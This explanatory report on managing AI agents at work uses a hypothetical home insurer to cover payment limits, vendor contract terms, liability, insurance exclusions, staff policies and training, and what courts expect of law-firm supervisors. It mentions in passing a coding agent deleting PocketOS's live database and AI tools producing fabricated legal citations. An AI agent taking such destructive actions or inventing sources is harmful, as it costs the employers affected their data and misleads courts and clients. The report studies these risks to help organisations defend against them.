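Some queries don't belong in the first row. A customer who asks whether the policy covers a new floor may spend money based on the answer, as Jake Moffatt did after asking Air Canada's chatbot about fares, so the agent should draft that answer for a handler. Even for simple queries, the agent needs access only to the file of the customer who is asking, and only after the insurer has confirmed that customer's identity.

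For small claims, checking every payment may cost more than it saves. A check that takes 6.2 minutes at €40 an hour costs about €4.13. If the average payment is €150 and 4% of payments should not have been made at all, the expected loss without a check is €6 per claim. A reviewer who catches half of the errors saves €3 per claim. At the same rates, checking a €20,000 claim saves €400, far more than the check costs.

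The insurer could therefore let the agent pay valid claims of up to €300, with a daily total of €6,000, while staff check a sample each week. The agent would refer any claim to staff if it involves an injury, a recent change of bank details or a reason to pay less than the customer asked for. The last condition matters because the calculation counts only the insurer's money, and an underpaid customer would bear the loss.

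A large refusal also needs a person's decision because the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions of this kind. The draft should show the clause, policy version and documents that support the refusal. The handler should write down the reason for the refusal before approving it, as IMDA suggests for high-risk actions, and may need far longer than 6.2 minutes. The agent's account should not have permission to send the letter or close the file, and the handler's password should not be stored anywhere the agent can read it.

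## Contracts with vendors, claims against them, and insurance

Tight access limits reduce the losses an agent's mistakes can cause, but some losses will remain. An employer that has compensated a customer or lost its own money will try to recover the money from the vendor. How much it can recover depends mainly on the contract, which the vendor usually wrote and the employer may have accepted with a click.

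### What three vendors promise

A warranty is a promise about a product, and the buyer can claim damages if the promise is untrue. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* contain very few warranties. Anthropic warrants that it has the authority to enter the contract and that doing so does not break its own corporate rules. It supplies its services and their output "as is", with no warranty that the output is accurate.

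In its services agreement of May 2025, OpenAI warranted that its services would match their documentation in all material respects. That would help an employer if a documented setting failed to stop an agent from sending emails, but not if the agent misread an insurance policy, because OpenAI disclaimed any promise of accurate output. In its standard online agreement, which dates from 2019 and is still posted, Microsoft warrants only that its online services will meet their service levels.

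An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's costs from a particular kind of claim. The vendors' indemnities mainly cover intellectual property claims. If a publisher sued the insurer because an agent's letter copied its text, the vendor would normally defend the case and pay any damages. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), a customer loses this protection for output if its staff ignore the relevant citation or safety features. None of the indemnities covers a wrongly refused insurance claim, a false statement about wiring or a deleted database.

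Customers also give indemnities, and these can be broader. Anthropic's customers must cover outsiders' claims about the data the customers put in or about prohibited uses. OpenAI's 2025 agreement required customers to cover claims related to "Customer Content", a heading that covered both input and output. If the lodger who got an electric shock had sued OpenAI over the letter, the insurer might have had to pay for OpenAI's defence.

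Microsoft requires customers to indemnify it, without a cap, against claims resulting from uses in which a failure could cause death, serious injury or physical damage, even if the claims allege that Microsoft itself was negligent. This special rule could apply to a visit sheet that a loss adjuster relies on to know whether the power is off.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI (2025 agreement) | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
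| Promise about quality | None | Services match their documentation | Services meet their service levels |
| Main indemnity for the customer | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
| Notable indemnity from the customer | Its own data; prohibited uses | Its content and applications; breaches of the agreement | Claims from high-risk uses, without a cap |
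| General cap | Fees paid in the past 12 months | Fees paid in the past 12 months | Fees paid in the past 12 months |

### Duties the contract places on the employer

Anthropic requires customers to decide where human review is appropriate before they use or share output, and to notify their users that factual statements need independent checking. An insurer that never told its claims handlers about the need for checking would breach its contract.

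OpenAI's November 2026 terms for its personal agents, called dots, and for related agentic features make the customer responsible for the actions these agents take. The customer must also provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes setting limits and reviewing what the agent does and sends. Microsoft makes customers responsible for the design and use of any agent they build with its AI services.

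A claimant can cite these duties as proof that the employer knew the output needed checking, and the vendor can cite them to argue that the employer's poor supervision caused the loss. The insurer once allowed 72 seconds per draft, which it would struggle to defend as appropriate oversight of a claim refusal.

Vendors can also change their terms. Anthropic can generally amend its terms on 30 days' notice, whereas Microsoft keeps the terms for an online service fixed for the length of a subscription, except for new features. According to Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026), it revised its terms on responsible AI use in July, August and November 2026. The employer should save a dated copy of the terms when it buys or renews, since a dispute may depend on wording that is no longer online.

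Trial features carry the least protection. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* provide no indemnity for beta services and limit the company's liability for them to $1,000 or the past 12 months' fees, whichever is less. Employers should not use these features for consequential work.

### A €600,000 loss and a €100,000 cap

A liability cap limits what one party can recover from the other. Suppose the insurer pays its vendor €100,000 a year, and the contract caps liability at 12 months' fees. The agent misreads a clause and overpays 20 claims a day by €500 each. Nobody notices for 60 working days, so the loss is 20 × €500 × 60 = €600,000. Even if the vendor is clearly at fault, the insurer can recover at most €100,000 from it, which leaves at least €500,000 uncovered.

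The shortfall can be larger in the first year, because the caps are based on fees already paid. If the insurer pays monthly and the error is found after three months, the cap is €25,000 and the shortfall is €575,000. Under "as is" terms the insurer may recover nothing, since a wrong output is not necessarily a breach of contract.

Vendors also exclude some types of loss entirely. Anthropic's exclusions include lost profits, lost data and damage to goodwill. The liability caps apply to both parties, but they do not limit indemnities under Anthropic's terms or OpenAI's 2025 agreement, so the customer's liability can exceed the fees it pays.

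English courts can refuse to enforce an unreasonable cap on liability in a supplier's standard terms under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977. In *St Albans City and District Council v International Computers Ltd* (1996), faulty software led a council to set its local tax too low. The supplier could not rely on its £100,000 cap, partly because it had £50 million of insurance. Courts are less willing to help experienced businesses that negotiated on equal terms. The Act will rarely help Anthropic's UK customers, because Irish law governs their contracts and disputes go to an arbitrator in Dublin.

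### What a large buyer can negotiate

The US government's version of the OpenAI agreement, approved in April 2026, suggests what terms a very large buyer can get. The government does not indemnify OpenAI, and disputes follow federal procedures rather than private arbitration. The liability cap doesn't apply to fraud, or to injury or death caused by the supplier's negligence. If OpenAI discontinues a service, the customer gets a refund for the unused part.

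The federal government's terms kept the 12-month cap, the "as is" clause and the customer's sole responsibility for judging output. Some of the changes it did get follow from federal procurement rules, so a private company of similar size could not count on getting them. Even the federal government did not get a promise of accurate output, so most employers should plan without one.

A large private employer can still ask for a higher cap on particular losses, such as data breaches. Some of its most useful requests are for access to logs, notice before the underlying model changes, and help in investigating errors. If the insurer used an agent to price life insurance, it would need the logs to meet its record-keeping duty under the EU AI Act.

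Small buyers usually have to accept standard terms, but they can compare vendors to avoid the worst terms. Financial firms in the EU have more leverage because the Digital Operational Resilience Act requires certain terms in their technology contracts. These include the vendor's help with incidents and, for critical or important functions, rights to inspect and audit. A vendor that wants these firms as customers has to offer the required terms even to small insurers.

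A specialist vendor may agree to a higher liability cap than the model's developer would. The higher cap is worth little if the vendor has few assets and its contract with the developer limits what it can recover. The insurer should ask for proof that the vendor has insurance before relying on the cap.

### Suing or sharing the cost with a developer

An employer that tries to avoid the cap by suing in negligence will probably fail, because vendors draft their caps to cover negligence too. A vendor's or developer's tort liability matters more when a third party, such as the lodger, has been injured.

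According to Pinsent Masons, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. If a handler chooses every step, the handler's choices are the most likely cause of harm, but if an agent chooses the steps, its design and testing matter more. The Taskforce adds that liability also depends heavily on the supervision that someone exercised or should have exercised, which is normally the employer's job.

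A system's broad purpose weighs against holding its developer liable. Developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harms, according to Legal IT Insider. The Taskforce also thinks developers are unlikely to be liable for misuse by a bad actor unless the AI was obviously dangerous or they failed to use a power to prevent the misuse. The maker of a claims tool can foresee incorrect claims letters much more easily than the developer of the underlying model, so the tool's maker is the more promising defendant.

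If the lodger wins damages from the insurer, the insurer can ask a developer or vendor at fault to share the cost. Mills & Reeve identify the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 as the basis for this. The insurer must show that the other party is also liable to the lodger for the same damage, and the court then divides the cost as it considers just and equitable. If the damages are €90,000 and the court puts the vendor's share at 40%, the insurer recovers €36,000. The insurer normally has two years from the judgment or settlement to bring this claim.

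The Act would not help the insurer recover the cost of the customer's kitchen floor from the vendor, because the insurer owes that money under its own policy and the vendor never promised the customer anything. Depending on its wording, a liability cap may also restrict a contribution claim against the vendor. An employer that bought its tool from a specialist vendor may have no contract with the model's developer. In that case the developer's cap does not bind the employer, but the employer still has to prove that the developer was liable to the injured person.

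### The EU's new product liability rules

Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) reports that the Taskforce found English law needs no special liability regime for AI. The EU has instead revised its rules on defective products through Directive 2024/2853, which applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. The Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defects even if they were not careless, and expressly treats software as a product, including software that runs on a vendor's servers.

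The directive seldom helps an employer directly, because only natural persons can claim under it, not companies. People can recover for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, but not for property used exclusively for professional purposes or data used for professional purposes. They cannot recover pure financial loss either. The insurer therefore could not claim its €600,000, and the customer could not claim for a wrongly refused payment.

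An employer can benefit indirectly if a person injured by a defective agent sues the manufacturer instead. The manufacturer can't use its contract with the employer to escape that claim. The injured person must prove the defect, but a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses.

It is uncertain whether the lodger could use these rules in an EU country, because the directive does not treat information itself as a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held under the previous directive that a newspaper was not a defective product even though it had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A vendor would argue that a false sentence about wiring likewise does not make its product defective. The lodger could answer that the defect was in the software, which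 retrieved a report on the wrong house.

An employer can also become a manufacturer itself if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service. Extensive retraining of an agent might count as such a modification. Mills & Reeve report the Taskforce's view that strict product liability in the UK, by contrast, covers only tangible products and will not reach most AI tools.

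### *Mobley v. Workday*

In the United States, discrimination law may give claimants another way to hold a vendor liable. Chang (2026) describes the leading case in *Algorithm as Agent*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software. Every application was rejected, some within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

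Federal employment discrimination laws cover an employer's "agent" (in the legal sense, not an AI agent) as well as the employer. Mobley argued that Workday was the employers' agent because they had handed it part of their hiring.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the complaint in January 2024 but allowed Mobley to amend it. In July 2024, she rejected the claims of intentional discrimination and let the claims of disparate impact continue. Disparate impact means that a practice disadvantages a protected group, even if nobody intended it to. Lin reasoned that the software took part in decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than merely applying the employers' criteria "in a rote way". If an employer used a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's supplier would not be the employer's agent.

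In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants can join. Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. In July 2025, Lin extended the collective to features from HiredScore, a company Workday had acquired. HiredScore's software makes recommendations that recruiters then review.

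In January 2026, Workday also argued that an earlier ruling letting job applicants bring disparate-impact claims for age discrimination had relied on deference to a federal agency, a practice the Supreme Court had since abolished. The court replied that the ruling did not depend on deference. On March 27, 2026, Mobley filed a third amended complaint and Workday asked for permission to appeal before trial. Chang, in an essay published in September, mentions no decision on that request and expects summary judgment within the next few years. No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

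Control is the hardest question for Mobley's theory, because a legal agent is subject to the control of the party it acts for, and employers cannot inspect Workday's decision rules. Chang answers that employers keep a right of control, since they can reconfigure features, audit results, override decisions or end the contract. The right to override decisions is good evidence of control, but the right to end the contract is weaker evidence, because almost every customer has it, even when the contractor is plainly not an agent.

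For recommendation tools, Chang would ask whether recruiters really decide or just approve what the software suggests. California's employment regulations already define "agent" to include a person who performs a function traditionally exercised by the employer, even through an automated system.

Employers remain liable for discrimination in their own hiring. Mobley could have sued them, and later claimants may sue both the employer and the vendor. Chang notes that Workday negotiates indemnities with its customers, so an employer should check whether its contract requires it to pay for the vendor's defence.

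### Which insurance might respond

The hypothetical insurer also buys insurance for its own risks. Few older policies mention AI, so cover depends on the type of loss.

| Policy | What it might cover | A likely gap |
|---|---|---|
| Professional indemnity | Clients' losses from careless service | The firm's own losses, such as overpaid claims |
| General liability | The lodger's injury | Purely financial losses |
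| Employers' liability | A loss adjuster's injury on a site visit | Injuries to people who are not employees |
| Employment practices liability | A rejected applicant's discrimination claim | Deliberate discrimination |
| Cyber | Restoring data after an attack | A deletion by an agent that had permission |
| Directors' and officers' liability | Claims against managers personally | Regulatory fines that the law does not allow firms to insure |

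The €500,000 shortfall is an example of the first gap. The insurer paid out its own money and owes nobody damages, so a liability policy would not normally cover the loss. PocketOS's loss of its database shows the problem with cyber cover, because no attacker broke in. Some cyber policies also cover accidental system failures, and an employer that lets agents change live software should look for one.

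Insurers have started to exclude AI explicitly. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. One removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (a category that includes defamation) arising out of generative AI. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. Most AI agents are built on generative models, so the exclusions would probably apply to them. They could bar cover for the lodger's claim even though a handler approved the letter, because American courts often read "arising out of" broadly.

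W. R. Berkley, a US insurer, has drafted a wider exclusion for directors' and officers', professional and fiduciary liability policies. It includes claims about inadequate AI policies or training, the same failings that make an employer directly negligent. Because such exclusions are optional, an employer has to read its policy at each renewal and ask in writing whether AI errors are covered.

A few companies sell insurance specifically for AI. In 2025 Armilla launched a policy, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, that can pay when an AI tool performs worse than expected. If the insurer's agent normally gets 4% of decisions wrong and a new model raises this to 10%, such a policy might cover losses from the increase. It would be less likely to cover losses from the original 4%, which the insurer knew about and accepted.

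Before agreeing to cover AI, an underwriter will usually want to know which agents the firm uses and for what, what they can access, how the firm tested them, who reviews their work and what the vendor's contract provides. In the UK, the Insurance Act 2015 requires a business to disclose every material circumstance it knows or ought to know, even if the insurer doesn't ask. If a firm carelessly fails to mention its agents and the underwriter would have charged a premium of €40,000 instead of €30,000, the underwriter can pay only three-quarters of any claim, which would be €67,500 of the lodger's €90,000. If the underwriter would have refused cover, it can pay nothing and return the premium.

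The answers also have to stay true. Suppose an insurer tells its underwriter that handlers open the documents behind every refusal, then gives the handlers too little time to do it. The insurer risks a dispute over cover when a customer or lodger has made a claim.

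## Writing a policy on AI use and training staff to follow it

If an insurer tells its underwriter that handlers open the documents behind every refusal, it needs a written rule that requires them to do so. That rule usually goes in an acceptable-use policy, which states which AI tools staff may use, for which tasks, with which data and with what checks. A court or regulator may later treat the policy as the employer's description of what careful work involves, so it should contain only rules that staff have the time and means to follow.

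### What the policy must settle

Most policies start with a list of approved products. For agents, the list should also give the account each product runs under and its connections, because the same product can search files for one employee and send email for another, depending on what IT has connected to it. The policy should also explain how to get a new tool approved. Staff who wait three months for an answer will probably use a personal account in the meantime.

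The policy should approve tasks separately from tools. An agent that is suitable for drafting claim letters may be unsuitable for ranking job applicants, and using it to rank them could make the employer the provider of a high-risk system under the EU AI Act.

Data rules usually forbid staff from pasting confidential information into public chatbots. Agents find much of their data themselves, so an employee could obey that rule while the agent opens a customer's medical report and copies a paragraph into an email to a plumber. The policy has to cover which data the agent may open and where it may send it, and the agent's permissions have to match the policy.

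The common rule "Review all AI output" leaves each handler to decide what a review involves. A better rule specifies which documents to open and which details to compare. For an insurance claim about a leak, these might include the policy wording in force on the day of the leak and the address on an electrician's report. Someone should time the check before the rule takes effect.

Staff may need to disclose AI use to several audiences. A customer may have a legal right to know that AI helped make a decision. A colleague who receives a draft needs to know whether anyone has checked it, and some courts want to know whether a lawyer used AI to write a filing. Staff can't tell from a bare instruction to "disclose AI use" which of these audiences to inform.

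Each agent also needs a named person responsible for it. That person knows what the agent can access, reads its logs, approves changes to it and can switch it off. A deputy takes over when they are away. For the claims agent, a claims manager is a better choice than someone in IT, who may not recognise when it wrongly refuses a claim.

Finally, staff need to know how to report errors. A handler who finds last year's policy wording in a draft may correct only that letter, although the agent may have used the same wording in a hundred other files. The AI policy should call for a report even when the handler caught the mistake in time, and set a short deadline because the vendor may delete its records after a few weeks.

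### Four published policies

Employers' written policies on AI differ widely. The City of Boston's *Interim Guidelines for Using Generative AI* (2023) encourage staff to experiment, but tell them to fact-check the results, disclose their use of AI and keep private information out of prompts. The Associated Press, a news agency, published stricter standards in August 2023. Its journalists could try ChatGPT but not use it to create publishable content, and they had to treat its output as unvetted source material.

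The Australian Government's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government*, whose second version took effect in December 2025, is addressed mainly to agencies, which must train their staff, keep a register of AI uses and name an accountable owner for each use the policy covers.

A US law firm with more than 1,600 lawyers adopted a much narrower rule on September 19, 2025, after one of them filed documents with fabricated quotations and wrong citations in an Alabama bankruptcy case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *One of the 100 Biggest American Law Firms Pays >$50K* quotes the court's description of this Cite Checking Policy. Every lawyer must check pleadings "in their entirety" and confirm that the cases are still good law and that the citations are accurate, correctly formatted and true to what the cases say. Lawyers may not delegate the duty to do these checks or to confirm that another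 lawyer on the file has done them.

| Policy | What staff may do | Required check | Who answers for the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| City of Boston | Experiment, without private data | Fact-check the content, especially if it is for the public or for a decision | The employee |
| Associated Press | Experiment, without creating publishable content | Verify output like any unvetted source | The journalists and editors |
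| US law firm | Covered by a separate AI policy | Check every citation in every pleading | The lawyers on the file |
| Australian Government | Mostly decided by each agency | Assess the impact of the uses it covers | A named owner for each covered use |

The law firm's rule has an advantage over the Boston and Associated Press rules because it applies whether or not anyone used AI. The lawyer in the Alabama case told the court that she had not personally used AI for the first of the faulty filings but knew that someone else had. A rule that applies only to "AI-generated content" works only if the last person in the chain knows where the text came from and admits it. The insurer could copy the firm's approach by requiring the same check of every refusal, whether a person or AI drafted it.

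The main gap in the Boston, Associated Press and law-firm policies, when applied to agents, is that they depend on a person reading the AI's text before it is used. Telling staff to treat AI text as unvetted doesn't help if the agent has already sent it in an email. The law firm's check would catch a false citation in an agent's draft, but not in a document the agent submitted to the court by itself.

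The Australian register and named owners would suit agents well, but the policy leaves the agencies to make most decisions about what a system may do unsupervised. PocketOS's staff would not have learned from any of the four to keep a powerful access token out of files that a coding agent could read.

### How policies fare in practice

*Where AI breaks—or breaks through*, from the IBM Institute for Business Value, reports on a survey that IBM and SurveyMonkey ran in the first half of 2026. It covered more than 8,400 full-time employees in 28 geographies, all with at least a basic awareness of AI. Sixty-four per cent had AI guidelines, and 65% said the guidelines lagged behind how they actually work. If the second figure holds among those who have guidelines, only about 22% of those surveyed have guidelines that fit their work (0.64 × 0.35).

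IBM sells AI systems and advice on adopting them, so it benefits if companies conclude that they need help. The finding is still plausible, because many employers wrote their first policies for chatbots, and someone can connect an agent to a new system in an afternoon.

For a larger survey, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie et al., 2025), the University of Melbourne and KPMG, which also advises companies on AI, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Only 40% of employees said their workplace had a policy or guidance on generative AI. Among those who used AI at work, 66% had relied on its output without checking its accuracy and 56% had made mistakes because of it. Almost half admitted to using AI in ways that broke company policy, such as uploading company information to public tools.

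The rise from 40% to 64% suggests that more employers now have policies, but the two surveys used different questions and had different respondents. Neither survey shows that having a policy reduces errors.

SHRM found that 8% of US workers use AI their organisation has not rolled out. This is lower than the Melbourne figures but compatible with them, because an employee can also break the rules with an approved tool, for instance by giving it data that the policy excludes. An employer that only searches its network for unapproved products would miss such breaches.

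### Whether a ban reduces use or hides it

The Melbourne survey also found that 57% of employees who used AI had hidden it and presented the AI's work as their own. Some of them broke no rule and may have wanted the credit. Because so many hide their use, employers often can't tell who is using AI, which makes a ban hard to enforce and its effects hard to measure.

Italy provides a natural experiment, though the ban there was national rather than an employer's. In spring 2023, an order from the data protection authority led OpenAI to block ChatGPT in Italy for about a month. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the output of more than 8,000 software developers in Italy and other European countries. Italian developers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools for getting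 around internet blocks rose significantly. Claims handlers might comply more with an employer's ban, because developers are unusually good at getting around blocks and had no employer threatening to dismiss them.

An employer's attitude affects how many people use AI. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) surveyed Danish workers in 11 occupations and found that 83% used chatbots where the employer encouraged it, compared with 47% elsewhere. A ban would presumably also reduce use, but many workers in the study used chatbots without encouragement.

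A ban probably both reduces AI use and drives some of it into hiding, and it can increase the number of errors that reach customers even if most staff obey it. Suppose 60 handlers at an insurer use an approved chatbot, and each makes one AI-related error a week. If colleagues' checks catch 80% of the errors, 12 get through. The insurer then bans the chatbot, but 20 handlers secretly keep using it on their phones. Nobody knows to check their work, so all 20 errors get through. If the original checks had caught only half of the errors, the ban would have reduced the number that got through from 30 to 20.

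A ban is therefore most useful where checking is poor or the possible harm is severe. It works better if software enforces it and staff have an approved tool for the same job. A ban on an action, such as sending a refusal without a handler's approval, is also easier to enforce than a ban on a product that everyone has at home.

### A firm that already had a checking rule

A New York case shows that a sensible rule can achieve little by itself. Loudon (2026), in *Attorney, law firm sanctioned for AI mistakes in court filing*, reports that a lawyer, Michael Sanders, submitted an appeal brief that cited nonexistent cases and attributed invented quotations to the state's highest court. His firm required lawyers to personally review and confirm AI-assisted work. Sanders admitted that he had not done so and could not remember which tool he had used.

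The rule did not stop Sanders from filing the brief, and the appeals court sanctioned both him and the firm, ordering him to pay $8,000 and the firm $2,500. The rule did make it easy to establish what Sanders had done wrong, and it may have helped the firm present the brief as one lawyer's lapse.

In the Alabama case, the court reprimanded the lawyer but did not sanction the firm, which had adopted its first AI policy in June 2023 and updated it in July 2025, before it knew about the faulty filings. Afterwards, the firm paid $55,721.20 in the other side's legal fees, checked the lawyer's other filings and trained its staff. The judge concluded that the firm had taken reasonable steps and had not acted in bad faith. He also ordered it to give every lawyer the opinion and both current policies, and to get an acknowledgement from each.

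The two results don't prove that the extra steps made the difference, since another court might have judged either firm differently. But both firms had an AI policy in force, and the false citations still reached a judge. Before filing, neither lawyer had to show anyone that the citations had been checked. An employer can build that step into the work. The firm's filing clerk could reject any brief without a signed list of checked citations, and the insurer's software could hold a claim denial until the handler has opened the insurance policy and typed a reason. A handler could still open the policy without reading it, which is one reason to train people as well.

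### Article 4 of the EU AI Act, before and after July 2026

Since February 2, 2025, Article 4 of the EU AI Act has required employers to address their staff's AI literacy. The Act defines this as the skills, knowledge and understanding people need to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harm. The article applies to all AI systems, including those that are not high-risk, such as the insurer's home-claims agent. It also covers contractors who use AI on the employer's behalf.

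According to Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), employers originally had to do their best to bring staff up to a "sufficient" standard of AI literacy. Since July 27, 2026, they have instead had to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy". Under the amendment, they need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. The European Union explains in the recitals that the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular.

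Under the old wording, an authority could have asked whether the insurer's handlers knew enough. It must now ask whether the insurer took suitable measures, which is easier to prove. The measures must still take account of the staff's knowledge and experience, the setting in which they use the system, and the people it affects. Giving the marketing team and the claims department the same video on writing prompts would be hard to defend under either version.

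In *AI literacy*, the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur expects employers to work out who uses which system and with what risks, design measures to fit, keep records and update the training. It says they do not need standardised courses, outside certificates, an AI officer or advance approval. The European Commission's *AI Literacy*, a set of answers published in 2025 under the old wording, warns that just asking staff to read the instructions may be ineffective and insufficient. The Commission also collects examples of employers' programmes, but according to its *AI talent, skills and literacy*, an employer that copies one is not presumed to comply.

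National market surveillance authorities enforce Article 4. According to the Commission's answers, enforcement was to start in August 2026, so the stricter duty applied for almost 18 months and lapsed a few days before the authorities could enforce it.

The penalties for breaching Article 4 are less clear, because the Act's list of fines omits it (Cabral, 2025). The Commission has said that countries could set penalties in national law, and that a penalty might be more likely after an incident caused by poor training. The Act gives injured people no right to compensation, but the Bundesnetzagentur notes that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care. For the insurer, a negligence claim after a wrong letter is probably a bigger risk than a fine under Article 4.

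The softening did not extend to Article 26's training requirement for people who oversee high-risk systems, as Lewis Silkin notes.

Interface, a European think tank, proposes three levels of training. Everyone gets general awareness training, people who use AI in their jobs learn to verify their particular system's output, and people who operate or oversee high-risk systems get a documented assessment of their competence. The scheme is practical, but it uses the Act's legal categories to decide who gets the top level. The handler who approves refusals of home claims would get only the middle level, although a wrong refusal can leave a family unable to repair its kitchen. The insurer should give that handler the top level anyway.

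The United States has no equivalent general duty. *The Department of Labor's Artificial Intelligence Literacy Framework* offers employers a common basis for training, and evaluating AI output is one of the framework's five content areas. AEI's *Advancing AI Literacy in the US Workplace* stresses that the framework is voluntary.

### Whether training reduces over-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting an AI system's output with less checking than its error rate warrants. The evidence on whether training reduces over-reliance is mixed, and much of it comes from schools.

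Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned pupils in their last year of high school to two groups, one of which read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it properly. Both groups then solved maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. The pupils adopted the wrong recommendations 52.1% of the time, and reading the text made no significant difference to this rate. The text may have done some harm, because the pupils who read it seem to have rejected more of the correct recommendations (under-reliance).

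A longer, more active course did better. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) describes a controlled classroom study of 116 pupils aged 13 to 15, in which a two-hour workshop reduced uncritical reliance on AI in a science task. The format may explain the better result, but the pupils were younger and the task different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Much longer training does not make professionals immune to errors in AI output. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of training that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three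 of the six patients. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points.

About 70% of the doctors chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have prevented an even larger drop. But the trial does show that a certificate for a 20-hour course is not enough to make someone a reliable check.

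Job experience seems to help more, but it isn't enough either. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. An insurer is probably making a mistake if it gives its review work to new recruits because the agent has already done the difficult part.

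*Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) is much older but has the most useful result for designing a course. The researchers trained 24 people to run a simulated process-control system with an automated adviser. Those who saw the adviser fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than those who had only been told that it could fail. The sample was small and the training did not eliminate the problem, but the result suggests that handlers should practise on wrong drafts instead of just hearing that drafts can be wrong.

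Employers shouldn't rely on staff to judge whether a course worked. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports a study in which people who knew more about AI overestimated their performance with ChatGPT by more than novices did. Knowledge tests are limited too, because the validated tests of AI literacy were built for students and the general population, according to a 2024 review cited by Interface. The insurer can better judge whether its course worked by counting the errors its handlers find.

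### A policy clause and training plan for the claims handlers

The clause below would suit the insurer's home-claims department. The names and details are invented.

1. **Tools.** Use only the approved claims agent, inside the claims system. Do not connect it to other software or give it a password.
2. **Tasks.** The agent may tell customers whether a document has arrived and may pay straightforward claims of up to €300 in full. It may only draft refusals, reduced payments and answers about cover. Do not use it to assess colleagues or job applicants.
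3. **Data.** Do not put customers' information into any other AI tool, including one on your own phone.
4. **Checks.** Before you approve a refusal, open the policy wording in force on the date of the loss and every document that the letter relies on. Check that each document belongs to this claim, then write the reason for the refusal in your own words. Do this whoever or whatever drafted the letter. If you are short of time, pause the queue.
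5. **Disclosure.** Do not delete the sentence telling the customer that AI helped to prepare the letter. Tell colleagues if you pass them a draft that you have not checked.
6. **Owner.** Maria Keller answers for the agent and can switch it off. Tom Adeyemi does this when she is away.
7. **Errors.** Report wrong drafts and unexpected actions to the owner on the same day, even if you corrected them in time. Include the claim number.

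The instruction to pause the queue is included because, without it, handlers would have to choose between following the checking rule and keeping up with their workload. The last item will work only if managers welcome the reports. In IBM's separate survey of 1,000 executives, 43% said employees don't feel safe raising concerns about AI output.

| When | What handlers do | What the insurer records |
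|---|---|---|
| Before first use (one hour) | Follow the kitchen floor claim through each of the agent's steps and see what the agent can open, change and send | Who attended, and the version of the material |
| The same week (two hours) | Review 20 closed claims, some with wrong drafts, then discuss what they missed | Errors found, and correct drafts rejected |
| Every three months (one hour) | Repeat the exercise with mistakes that staff have reported since | The same two figures |
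| Before a change of model or tool | Learn what has changed and review a few drafts from the new version | The date and the results |

Without the briefings on new models, the plan takes seven hours per person in the first year. For nine reviewers at €40 an hour, that costs €2,520, so the plan pays for itself if it prevents six errors of €500 each.

The insurer has to record the correct drafts that handlers reject, because training can make people more suspicious without making them more accurate. Suppose that after the course reviewers catch 70% of wrong drafts instead of 50%, but also reject 20% of correct drafts instead of 7%. With 16 wrong and 384 correct drafts a day, they catch about three more errors and reject about 50 more correct drafts. Sorting those out at ten minutes each takes more than eight hours and costs about €330 a day. Catching the extra errors is worth about €1,600 a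 day, so the course is still worthwhile, but some customers with valid claims will wait longer for their money. The next practice session should include more correct drafts, and handlers should have to point to the document that shows a draft is wrong before they reject it.

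## What courts have expected of supervisors in law firms

After an employer writes a policy and trains its staff, someone still has to make sure people follow the policy. Law firms provide the fullest record of what courts expect of that person, because court filings are usually public and opposing lawyers have a strong motive to look for mistakes in them. Invented citations are also easy to prove, since anyone with a legal database can search for the case.

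Lawyers also have written duties to supervise. States adopt their own versions of the American Bar Association's (ABA) Model Rules. Rule 5.1 requires a firm's managers to make reasonable efforts to put in place measures that give reasonable assurance of ethical conduct. Direct supervisors must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the lawyers under them comply. Rule 5.3 creates similar duties to supervise paralegals and other non-lawyers. The ABA's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies these rules to generative AI. Under the opinion, managers must set clear policies on its use, and how much its output must be checked depends on the tool and the task.

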